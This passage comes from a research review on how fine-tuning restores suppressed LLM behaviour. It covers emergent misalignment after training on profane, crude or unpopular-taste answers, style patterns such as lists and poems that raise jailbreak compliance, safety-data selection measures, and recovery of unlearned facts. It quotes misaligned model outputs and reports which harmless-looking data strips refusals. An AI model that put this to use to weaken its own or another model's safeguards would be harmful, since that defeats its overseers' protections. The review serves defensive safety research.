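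A base model could help separate the two sources. Researchers could give it the same question in a dialogue between close friends and in one between strangers, and let it write the reply. If its replies to friends were less accurate, the association would exist before any alignment training. If they were equally accurate, human ratings or the rewriting itself would be more likely causes.

### Swearing, and a judge that dislikes it

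The 2025 LessWrong forum post *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes an experiment that controlled content more tightly. The experimenter asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to explain topics taken from Wikipedia article titles, then had another model rewrite the explanations with frequent swearing but the same facts. Two models screened the results and rejected any that insulted the reader, added speculation or demeaned a group of people, which left about 2,000. The screening was imperfect, but 30 accepted answers checked by hand were satisfactory.

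The experimenter fine-tuned one copy of the model on the profane answers and another on the originals, then asked both models the eight questions commonly used in research on emergent misalignment. The automatic judge was unreliable. It gave 10 out of 100 for alignment to a reply that told a bored user about the Svalbard seed vault in excited, profane language.

The experimenter switched to a different judge and told it that profanity did not count as misalignment if the message was helpful and harmless. In a check on 500 training examples, the new judge was less biased but still marked down acceptable answers that were gruff or sassy.

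The experimenter therefore read the 75 answers with the worst scores. Ten were clearly malicious and two were selfish but not malicious. The other 63, or 84 percent, were neither. In one answer that scored 0, the model used its one wish to ask for the complete FBI file on the rock band The Doors. In another with the same score, which was more troubling, the model asked the user to track down a woman who had left town.

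The judge was wrong about most of these answers, but the effect did not come only from its errors, because the control model gave no malicious answers. The ten cases come from the bottom of the ranking, so they do not show how often misalignment occurs. One person made nearly all the judgements, and family members checked ten of them.

Most of the answers sounded as if they came from a person who swears a lot. They were blunt and sometimes boorish, but rarely showed the theatrical evil of models trained on insecure code. This fits the idea of persona features, in which each kind of training data brings out a different character. The experimenter also found that models from the major companies gave some misaligned answers when told to swear, without any fine-tuning, so the association between swearing and bad conduct was already in those models.

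Pretraining is the obvious source of the rudeness, since people who swear in online text are often angry or rude. Alignment may also play a part, because it teaches assistants not to swear. Training on profanity reverses this and may weaken other behaviours learned with it. To test how much the swear words themselves contribute, the experimenter proposed letting the original model continue an answer from the first swear word. If it became as boorish as the fine-tuned model, fine-tuning would only have needed to make the swear words likely.

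The judge's bias also matters for studies that don't involve profanity, because any training text that makes a model curt or crude could raise its measured misalignment on the same eight questions. The downvoted chemistry answers that Zhang and colleagues collected may be an example, since some of them were probably rude.

### Odd answers and old names

Training data can cause misalignment even when it contains nothing harmful, but most experiments showing this change what the answers say. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, another 2025 post, describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1-nano on 200 correct answers about excrement, written by Claude Sonnet 4. For example, the answer to a question about what might be on a pavement was "Dog poo". The fine-tuned model occasionally gave dangerous answers to unrelated questions, such as advice to mix household cleaning products.

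A control model trained on ordinary answers to the same questions gave fewer harmful replies. But the ordinary answers name different things on the pavement, so they differ from the odd ones in content as well as tone. The odd answers were also much harder for the model to predict at the start of training. Their loss began at about 6, compared with about 3 for the control (perplexities of roughly 400 and 20), and both fell to about 1, so the model trained on odd answers had to change more.

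One reader of the post tested whether surprise was enough to cause misalignment by rewriting the odd answers in mystical language, so that a farmer spreading manure became "consciousness fertilizing itself as earth". The loss for the rewritten answers began even higher, at about 7, but they caused less misalignment. The subject was still largely excrement, but the register had changed from crude to solemn, so this small follow-up is closer to a test of style than the original experiment. It suggests that a style's associations matter more than how unusual it is, though both results are informal.

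Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unpopular tastes in music, architecture and similar subjects. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 15.9 percent of the time on average. Popular tastes, expressed in the same contexts and just as forcefully, caused notably less misalignment. Woodruff also made longer versions that explained each preference, and varied how strongly they expressed it. Unpopular tastes still caused misalignment when the answers were mild and well explained, so the content of the answers mattered more than their style here.

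Fine-tuning a model on opinions about one topic can similarly shift its opinions on others. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 dry questions about economics with either left-leaning or right-leaning answers. The model's views on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste shifted in the same direction as the answers. People who hold one of these views often hold the others, and the model had presumably learned this from human-written text. However, the two sets of answers made different claims, so the effect does not come from style.

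In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. When asked about other things, the model then behaved as though it were living in the 19th century, for example by describing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. The old names could be considered a change of style, since an old name and a modern one can refer to the same bird, but they were also content, since they were the answers the model had to learn.

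Of these experiments, this one gives the clearest sign that an association from pretraining returned. The bird names contain no information about telegraphs, so the model must have learned from other text that the names and the telegraph belong to the same period. A weakened safeguard or a judge's dislike of old-fashioned language also seems unlikely to produce a claim about the telegraph. However, *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* describes its explanation as post hoc, and distinguishes this from predicting how a model will generalise from a new dataset.

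### Lists, poems and refusals

The format of a request can weaken a model's safeguards without making the model hostile. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) split harmful requests from seven existing tests into a core, such as "chemical warfare agents", and a style pattern, such as "create a list of". Of 36 models, 32 complied more often with the full requests than with the cores alone.

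However, removing the pattern sometimes changes what the user is asking for. "Chemical warfare agents" on its own could be a request for an encyclopedia entry. In a more controlled test, the researchers added fixed phrases to 50 harmful requests. Phrases asking for a list raised the attack success rate by only 1.5 percentage points on average, while those asking for Shakespearean English raised it by 28.7 points.

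They then tested whether fine-tuning makes a format more dangerous. They took 1,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca, reduced each to its core, and made versions that began or ended with a request for a list or a poem. GPT-4o wrote a new answer to every version. The task stayed the same across versions, but the answers were not strict rewrites of each other, since a poem about marketing leaves out things an article would include.

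Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning on any version of the data. The increase was largest when the harmful request asked for the same format as the training data. Training on lists also caused the largest increase for requests in other formats, while the original, varied instructions raised compliance the least. Mixing in instructions without a style pattern reduced the effect. Placing the pattern at the beginning or the end made little difference.

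The model had apparently learned to comply with requests for lists in general, not just those containing the words "Create a list to". Xiao and colleagues checked this by testing it on harmful requests that asked for a list in other words, and the attack success rate still rose significantly. The increase was much smaller when the training and test requests shared the word "Create" but did not both ask for a list.

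The harmful request's resemblance to the training instructions matters here, much as it did for the questions about invented authors. Resemblance to pretraining text explains little, and the association between style and compliance may even come from alignment. In the public instruction data for the OLMo models, the researchers found that phrases were more common if they came from requests whose style had increased compliance. Most instructions in this style are harmless, so a model can learn to answer requests written that way.

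This explanation led to a defence called SafeStyle, which adds 50 refusal examples to the training data, with requests written in the same style as the other examples. The researchers tested it with 10,000 harmless examples in each of six styles. They compared it with adding refusal examples in their original, varied styles and with Qi and colleagues' penalty, which limits changes to the first few tokens of an answer.

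| Style | No defence | Penalty on first tokens | Refusals in varied styles | SafeStyle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | +0.5 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +0.6 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | −1.0 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | −6.5 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | +0.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | +0.2 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

*Change in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's attack success rate on harmful requests in the training style, in percentage points, from Xiao and colleagues.*

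With refusals in varied styles, compliance still rose for poems, news stories and legal documents, whereas SafeStyle lowered it for all six styles. Matching the style helped most for Shakespearean English. Matching matters less for ordinary mixed data. Fine-tuning the same model on Dolly, a general set of instructions, raised compliance by 41.6 points without a defence, but compliance fell by 3.7 points with refusals in varied styles and by 4.5 with SafeStyle.

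The penalty on first tokens worked almost as well as SafeStyle in most of these tests, which suggests that the harm came mainly through the opening of the answer, as the shallow alignment account predicts. The penalty was not reliable in every model. Gemma-3-12B's compliance with requests in Shakespearean English still rose by 26.7 points. The penalty also often left models worse at the style they were supposed to learn.

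A biased judge is harder to rule out. GPT-4o decided whether an answer was harmful, and a vague poem about a weapon may count as compliance without helping anyone to build one. The researchers compared GPT-4o with two other judges using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is how often two judges agree and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90 percent of answers and chance alone would give 50 percent, κ is 0.8. The actual values were 0.767 and 0.858. This is strong agreement, but judges that are themselves language models could share the same mistake. A human reading of the poems, like the one in the profanity experiment, would show how many contained anything dangerous.

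### Matching the length of answers

Differences in length can give a false impression of how easily behaviour returns. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice to see whether a model that had changed once would change again. Each of their 6,000 questions had both a risky answer and a safe one written by GPT-4o. During training, they repeatedly asked the model the eight standard questions, 50 times each.

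Training on risky advice quickly made the model misaligned. Training on about 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to reverse this, and the model stayed aligned even when the researchers trained it on the risky advice again. These results might suggest that emergent misalignment is very shallow and that a little good data gives lasting protection.

The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, so they adjusted the safe answers to a similar length and repeated the experiment. This time the realigned model could become misaligned again, and they saw similar trends with medical advice. In their abstract, they say that rapid realignment largely disappeared after this correction. Their detailed results support only the narrower conclusion that the lasting protection disappeared, and they still mention realignment soon after the adjustment.

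Rao and colleagues did not establish why length mattered. One possible reason is that longer answers contain more training signal. If safe answers had 300 tokens and risky ones had 100, 40 safe examples would contain as many tokens as 120 risky ones. Training on long answers may also teach a model to add caveats, which would lead the judge to rate its replies as more aligned. Or shortening the answers may have removed some of the warnings and explanations that made the originals effective, in which case the experiment changed content as well as length.

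Both directions of training are therefore sensitive to length, and claims of fast recovery, such as the one by Huang and colleagues, need the same check. To test whether length or content protects the model, researchers could train copies of it on equal numbers of tokens from three sets of safe advice: short answers, the same answers padded with neutral facts, and long answers with detailed warnings. Length would be responsible if the padded answers protected the model as well as the detailed ones, whereas if only the detailed answers worked, the protection would come from their content.

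## Measures that try to forecast what will return

Rao and colleagues noticed the effect of answer length only after they had trained their models. Several groups have proposed measures meant to predict, before fine-tuning, whether a dataset will bring suppressed behaviour back. Most compare the new training examples with a reference, such as known harmful examples, the alignment data or the model's own outputs. Most tests of these measures concern lost refusals, and none concerns the recall of books.

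### Closeness to harmful examples

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, asked which harmless examples do the most damage to an aligned model's refusals. They compared each candidate with ten harmful requests and their harmful answers, in two ways. The first takes the model's final-layer activations at the last token of each answer, its hidden state, and computes the cosine similarity of two such lists:

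cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The second uses gradients. If a model takes one small training step on example z, with learning rate η, its loss on another example z′ falls by approximately

η · g(z)·g(z′),

where g is the gradient of the loss. If z is a recipe and z′ is a harmful answer, a positive product means that training on the recipe makes the harmful answer more likely. The researchers used only the first ten tokens of each answer. They also rescaled the gradients to equal length, because short answers otherwise ranked highest.

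Ranking examples by their similarity to harmful gradients alone did not work. On Alpaca, the 100 lowest-ranked examples led to an attack success rate of 53.1 percent, compared with 46.6 percent for the 100 highest-ranked. On Dolly the figures were 47.9 and 4.9 percent, the reverse of what the ranking predicted. The researchers therefore added safe answers to the same ten requests and used the difference:

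score(z) = g(z)·g_harm − g(z)·g_safe,

where g_harm and g_safe are average gradients. The harmful and safe answers respond to the same requests, so the subtraction removes much of what they have in common. Suppose one example has a similarity of 0.05 to the harmful gradient and 0.04 to the safe one, while another has 0.02 and −0.06. The second is less similar to the harmful answers, but its score is 0.08 and the first example's is only 0.01.

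| Fine-tuning examples | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 with the closest hidden states | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 with the highest gradient scores | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| 100 with the lowest gradient scores | 3.8% | 17.5% |
| Whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

*Attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning, from He and colleagues.*

Fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8 percent, no more than fine-tuning on the top-ranked harmless examples from Alpaca. The gradient score was less reliable at identifying safe examples. On Dolly, the lowest-ranked examples did more damage than random ones, though results varied enough between runs that this could be chance.

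Much of the ranking reflected format. The Alpaca examples with the closest hidden states were all lists, and 45 of the 100 chosen by gradient asked for a list. He and colleagues then selected 100 mathematical examples by searching for words such as "Calculate" and "Convert". These gave an attack success rate of 56.3 percent, which was most of the rate achieved by gradient matching. A set of 100 lists found in a similar way gave 39.4 percent.

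Rewriting the answers to 100 random examples as lists, for instance by adding "1." at the start, raised the rate from 13.0 to 55.5 percent. The content barely changed, so the format must have caused the increase. Ordinary answers don't begin with a refusal either, but their openings vary. If every answer begins with "1.", training may make that opening probable enough to displace the refusal.

The two-sided gradient score also ranked school mathematics problems from GSM8K correctly, with 53.4 percent for the top 100, 41.0 percent for a random 100 and 19.4 percent for the bottom 100. Ranking by hidden states reversed the order, with 18.3 percent for the top and 47.3 percent for the bottom. Alpaca examples chosen with Llama-2-7B-Chat also did more damage than random ones to three other models, though by a smaller margin in each than in Llama-2-7B-Chat itself. In Gemma-7B-Instruct, the gradient-selected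 examples gave 48.8 percent and random ones 34.2 percent.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) retested gradient rankings on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and on two versions of it with extra safety training. Fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples ranked least harmful still produced attack success rates of 53 to 55 percent, compared with 63 to 83 percent for random examples. The lowest-ranked examples under a second method (Guan and colleagues, 2025) produced rates of 62 to 71 percent, and in one of the three models they did more damage than random examples. Guo and colleagues conclude that the direction of the gradient affects how severe the damage is, but that removing the most dangerous examples does not make a dataset safe.

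The retest's description of the first method mentions only a harmful reference, not the safe answers. He et al. had already obtained almost the same figure, 53.1 percent, from the lowest-ranked Alpaca examples in their own one-sided ranking. The retest therefore confirms a known weakness of the one-sided ranking but is not strong evidence against the two-sided one.

### Closeness to the alignment data

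*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* ranks the alignment examples instead of the fine-tuning examples. The researchers started from base models and trained them to follow instructions, mixing in safe answers to harmful prompts. They had 7,774 such answers and scored each answer a by its average similarity to the later fine-tuning dataset D:

s(a) = (1 / |D|) · Σ cos(h(a), h(z)), summed over the examples z in D,

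where h is the hidden state at the last token. They built separate models with the most similar, the least similar or a random selection of 1,000 or 5,000 safe answers. They then fine-tuned each model on Alpaca, Samsum, 100 lists or 100 harmful examples.

Four models, four fine-tuning datasets and two selection sizes make 32 comparisons without any extra defence. In 31 of them, the model aligned on the least similar answers gave fewer harmful replies than the model aligned on the most similar answers, though the size of the difference varied greatly.

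| Model and fine-tuning data | Safe answers used | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, Samsum | 5,000 | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Samsum | 1,000 | 88.3% | 84.0% | 68.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 5,000 | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 1,000 | 48.3% | 56.3% | 45.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, harmful examples | 5,000 | 67.0% | 66.7% | 69.7% |

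*Share of harmful replies after fine-tuning, selected from the results of *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*.*

The abstract gives 10.33 percentage points as the largest reduction, which matches the first row, but the second row shows a reduction of 20 points. The last two rows break the expected pattern. The random selection did worst with 1,000 safe answers and fine-tuning on Alpaca, and the least similar selection did worst with harmful fine-tuning examples. Alpaca often breaks the pattern, with the random selection doing worst in five of its eight comparisons.

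Some of the difference also existed before fine-tuning. Among the Llama-2-13B models aligned with 5,000 safe answers, those aligned on the most similar examples started with an average of 16.7 percent harmful replies, compared with 10.3 percent for those aligned on the least similar. This could account for much of the gap in the first row. The Llama-2-7B models started with almost equal rates, and their later gaps were mostly smaller.

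Any two selections of 5,000 must also share at least 2,226 answers, because only 7,774 were available. This overlap probably makes the effect of similarity look smaller than it is. The amount of alignment data mattered too. When Llama-2-7B was aligned on all 7,774 answers and then fine-tuned on Alpaca, 32.3 percent of its replies were harmful, a lower share than with any of the selections.

Huang and colleagues' theory suggests one explanation, though it cannot be the whole one. A selection of similar answers may be less varied and so easier to undo. But a random selection should be the most varied of the three, and it did worse than the least similar selection in nearly every comparison.

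Similarity among the fine-tuning examples also mattered. The researchers sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters by hidden state and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples from a cluster of lists. They report that the resulting model was 15.7 percent more harmful than one fine-tuned on the examples closest to harmful ones. They found this cluster without comparing it to any harmful examples, so a uniform format may be a warning sign by itself.

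### Distance from the model's own outputs

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, used the size of an example's gradient and ignored its direction. The gradient norm is

G = ‖∇L‖ = √(sum of the squares of all the gradient's components),

where L is the aligned model's loss on the example before fine-tuning. It is large when training on the example would change the model a lot.

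At the output layer, the model turns a score for each possible token into a probability. For one target token, the gradient with respect to these scores is the list of predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted at the target. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the target has a probability of 0.9, the components are −0.1 and 0.1, and the norm is √(0.01 + 0.01), or about 0.14. If the target has a probability of 0.01, the components are −0.99 and 0.99, and the norm is about 1.40, which is about ten times as large. A high gradient norm usually means that the text is far from what the model would have written.

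Bach and colleagues fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 examples from Dolly. They chose the examples with the highest norms, those closest to the median, or a random set.

| Examples | Mean answer length | Mean loss per token | Mean gradient norm | Attack success, Qwen2.5-7B | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High gradient | 11.5 tokens | 5.23 | 16.77 | 18.4% | 15.1% |
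| Random | n/a | n/a | n/a | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Moderate gradient | 54.6 tokens | 2.33 | 3.89 | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Low gradient | 201.7 tokens | 1.67 | 1.35 | n/a | n/a |

*Results from Bach and colleagues. The lengths, losses and norms come from a separate check of 10,000 Dolly examples with Qwen. Before fine-tuning, the attack success rates were 2.1 and 3.2 percent.*

High-gradient examples also left the models closer to their base versions. Qwen's KL divergence from its base model was 0.14 after high-gradient examples, 0.15 after random ones and 0.18 after moderate ones. Its divergence from the original aligned model was 0.25, 0.23 and 0.17 respectively. Llama's divergences from its base model followed the same order, at 0.51, 0.55 and 0.68. The researchers see this as support for elasticity, the tendency of a model to move back towards its pretrained state.

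The high-gradient examples were mostly very short answers, many of them from classification tasks and questions about a supplied passage. An aligned assistant usually replies at greater length, so it gives a bare one-word answer a low probability. A base model lacks this tendency, so training that weakens it can bring the two models' predictions closer together, even if the training text does not resemble pretraining text such as web pages or novels.

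Length also affects the measure directly. The gradient for a whole answer is normally an average over its tokens, and averaging n unrelated gradients shrinks the norm by a factor of about √n. The low-gradient answers were 17.5 times as long as the high-gradient ones, which alone could make their norms about four times smaller. The actual difference was about twelvefold, so the higher loss on the short answers probably contributed too. Bach and colleagues' method lengthened training by about half, and they did not compare it with removing short answers, which would take much less computation.

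They tested whether limiting the size of each update would work as well as selecting moderate-gradient examples. In a sequence of four fine-tuning tasks, Qwen's average attack success rate was 36.7 percent with all the data, 31.2 percent with tighter limits on the gradient, and 10.2 percent with only moderate-gradient examples. They conclude that the choice of examples matters more than the size of the updates. But their training method, AdamW, already rescales updates by the recent size of the gradients, so limiting the gradient would have had little effect on the updates. A random fifth of the data, the same amount as the moderate-gradient selection, gave 31.1 percent, so the selection's advantage did not come from using less data.

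Low-gradient examples preserved refusals even better in all three models tested this way, with an attack success rate of 8.4 percent in Qwen, though the models learned the new tasks slightly less well. Moderate-gradient examples also preserved refusals better than random ones when Alpaca replaced Dolly as the first dataset, with attack success rates of 10.4 and 19.0 percent respectively.

Distance from the model's outputs is unlikely to predict every kind of return. In the informal experiment with answers about excrement, the mystical rewrites had a higher initial loss than the crude originals but caused less misalignment. Lists may be another exception. A list of five health tips is long and fairly predictable, so its gradient norm is probably low, yet lists were among the most damaging examples in the study by He and colleagues. Nobody has ranked the same examples by both measures to see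 which predicts the damage better.

### Directions inside the model

Gradient norms say nothing about which behaviour will change. Measures based on internal directions try to predict this too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, a method from Chen and colleagues that starts from a plain description of a trait such as dishonesty. As in the study by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, the vector v is a difference in average activations, here between answers with the trait and answers without it. One can then score a dataset by how far its answers lie along this direction compared with the model's own:

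score = average of [h(x, y) − h(x, ŷ)]·v / ‖v‖,

where y is the training answer to prompt x, ŷ is the answer the model would give, and h is the model's activations. If the training answers average 3.1 along a "dishonesty" vector and the model's own answers average 1.1, the score is 2. This suggests that fine-tuning will push the model towards dishonesty.

A score based on how strongly text activates harmful features can be high for text that describes harmful behaviour without endorsing it. The human-written pages that Vetter and colleagues used strongly activated these features, but they caused almost no misalignment in models that stayed coherent.

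Using sparse autoencoders, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found that features linked to training data that causes misalignment lay closer to features for harmful behaviour than features linked to other data did. This held for several subjects, including health, career and legal advice. Removing the training examples nearest to toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5 percent. This worked much better than removing random examples, and also better than the obvious alternative of removing examples that a language model judged to be harmful.

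Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, looked for sensitive directions in the weights. They started from an approximation for how much a small change Δ in the weights alters a model's safe answers:

damage ≈ ½ · ΔᵀFΔ.

The Fisher matrix F measures how strongly the probabilities of the safe answers depend on each direction in the weights, and a small change in a sensitive direction can affect those probabilities more than a large change elsewhere. Suppose two directions have sensitivities of 100 and 0.01, and Δ is the change in the weights. A change of 1 along the second direction gives ΔᵀFΔ = 0.01, and adding a change of 0.1 along the first raises this to 1.01.

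The researchers argue that fine-tuning can enter sensitive directions even if its first step avoids them. After training for a time t, the weights have moved by approximately

−t·g + ½t²·(∇g)g,

where g is the initial gradient and ∇g describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The first term may have no component in the sensitive directions while the second does. Movement there then grows with t², and the damage grows with its square, or t⁴, so doubling the training time early on multiplies the damage by 16. If this is right, the gradient before training can be a poor guide to later damage, which would be a problem for the measures based on it. The experiments checked whether a few directions dominate the Fisher matrix, but did not test the t⁴ law directly.

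They then calculated an Overlap Score for models fine-tuned on seven datasets. The score is ΔᵀFΔ, calculated with compressed versions of Δ and F. Another model rated how harmful the fine-tuned models' replies were.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Samsum | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 1.76 |
| GSM8K, 100 random examples | 3.42 | 1.38 |
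| Alpaca, 100 examples chosen by gradient matching | 3.68 | 3.70 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 |

*Average harmfulness on a scale of 1 to 5 after full fine-tuning, from Springer and colleagues.*

The Overlap Score was higher for the bad medical advice and the openly harmful examples than for ordinary data, but anyone who read the medical advice would see that it was dangerous. A measure is most needed for the harmless-looking selection from Alpaca, which the score did not clearly separate from ordinary data. The score also did not track harmfulness when the researchers trained with LoRA.

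Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk before deployment. However, the score is calculated from the change in the weights, so one must fine-tune the model first, and by then one could test it on harmful requests instead. The score could still help explain why a model failed, or help check a model during training when a full safety test would be too slow.

### How accessible a forgotten fact remains

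How likely something is to return also depends on how well it was suppressed. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined unlearned models before any further training. They asked questions that pointed to a forgotten author, one of TOFU's invented authors, without giving the name. They kept only the questions that the model didn't answer with the name, then checked whether the name was still available inside the model.

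To do this, they took activations from the middle and later layers and estimated which tokens these would lead the model to produce. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, multiplies a layer's activations by the average effect that small changes there have on a later layer. It then converts the result into a score for every token. A name counts as accessible if any part of it is among the ten highest-scoring tokens at any of the layers and positions checked. If A is the share of questions for which this happens, the final measure is

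J-Access = (A_unlearned − A_never taught) / (A_original − A_never taught).

If the name is accessible for 80 percent of questions in the original model, 20 percent in a model that never learned the authors and 50 percent in the unlearned model, J-Access is 0.5. A score of 0 means the name is no more accessible in the unlearned model than in a model that never learned it.

Song and colleagues applied the measure to 398 public models made with eight unlearning methods. The median score was 0.69, and in 85 percent of the models the names were more accessible than in a model that had never learned them. They then retrained selected models on questions about some of the forgotten authors and tested them on questions about the rest, subtracting any gain that also appeared in the model that had never learned the names.

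J-Access is a fairly good guide to how fast a model recovers but a weak one to how much it recovers. Its rank correlation was −0.70 with the number of training steps needed and +0.35 with the amount recovered. Rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Under standard assumptions, these figures mean that when two models are compared, the one with the higher score recovers faster about 75 percent of the time and recovers more about 62 percent of the time.

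The score's correlation with the amount recovered was still +0.33 after the researchers controlled for ordinary measures of forgetting and general ability. Among models that had passed the usual test of forgetting, for which a developer would most need a warning, the correlation was only +0.18, equivalent to ranking about 56 percent of pairs correctly. A version of the score that also covered other words in the answers did better, with a correlation of +0.71 within unlearning methods.

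The J-Access measure could not predict which facts would return after retraining. Its broader version scored 0.555, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.504 when the researchers decided in advance whether high or low values should predict recovery. A much simpler measure, the probability that the model gave the correct answer before retraining, scored 0.582. One possible explanation is that unlearning blocks a shared route to many facts, and retraining reopens the whole route.

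The researchers also tried training models to lower their J-Access scores. The average score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that returned after retraining rose from 28.3 to 38.7 percent. Results on an independent test of how deeply the facts had been erased hardly changed. The training had apparently lowered the scores without removing the facts.

J-Access describes the model and does not depend on the later training text, so it cannot be used to predict whether a novel or a set of machine-written stories would bring back more of what the model had forgotten. The retraining data also had the same question format as the forgotten facts, which Yoon and colleagues found especially effective for recovery. A better forecast might combine J-Access with a measure of the new text, even one as simple as the Levenshtein similarity they used.

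### The missing comparison with pretraining text

None of these studies measured how far the fine-tuning text was from the pretraining corpus, although Liu and colleagues' explanation of their results with novels depends on that distance. Bach and colleagues measured the distance between a fine-tuned model and its base version, which is a result of the training and not a property of the text.

The nearest attempt at a forecast is a check in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. The paper used Min-K% Prob, a method that looks at the least probable tokens in a text. A text from the training data should contain few tokens to which the model assigns very low probability. The paper's fine-tuning examples, including the lists, probably had not been in Llama-2-7B-Chat's training data. If so, text can undo refusals without having been in the training data. But the method tests for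 earlier exposure, and a text can closely resemble pretraining documents without being one of them.

Fully open models such as OLMo, whose pretraining data and weights are both public, would allow a direct test. Researchers could search the pretraining data for exact matches with each fine-tuning passage and, separately, for the documents most similar to it. This would distinguish the two meanings of overlap in the book experiments.

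A cheaper measure needs only the base and aligned versions of a model:

s(x) = [log p_base(x) − log p_aligned(x)] / n,

where n is the number of tokens in passage x. If a page of a novel has an average loss of 2.8 under the base model and 3.3 under the aligned one, it scores +0.5. A machine-written story with losses of 2.0 and 1.6 scores −0.4. A positive score means that the passage is more typical of the base model than of the assistant. If fine-tuning shifts a model between the voices it learned in pretraining, this score should predict recall better than the loss under either model alone.

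Any such measure also needs a fairer test than most existing ones have had. Bach et al. and He et al. tried their rankings on additional datasets, but they ranked examples within a dataset and did not predict how much damage a whole new dataset would do. None of the studies of lost refusals compared its measure with answer length alone.

The same text can also have very different effects depending on the model and the training method, so a forecast must take account of these as well as the text. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, the attack success rate was 75.4 percent if they updated all the weights but only 2.4 percent with LoRA. Springer and colleagues found that fine-tuning on GSM8K raised the harmfulness score of Qwen's replies to 3.42 but Llama's to only 1.38.

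A fair test would fix the measure before applying it to new datasets, then compare its predictions with those from answer length, average loss, format and a language model's assessment of the data. It would also need many datasets, because a useless measure can score well by chance on a few. With seven, as in the study by Springer and colleagues, such a measure would reach a rank correlation of at least 0.71 about one time in twenty. With 30, the correlation it would reach that often falls to about 0.31.
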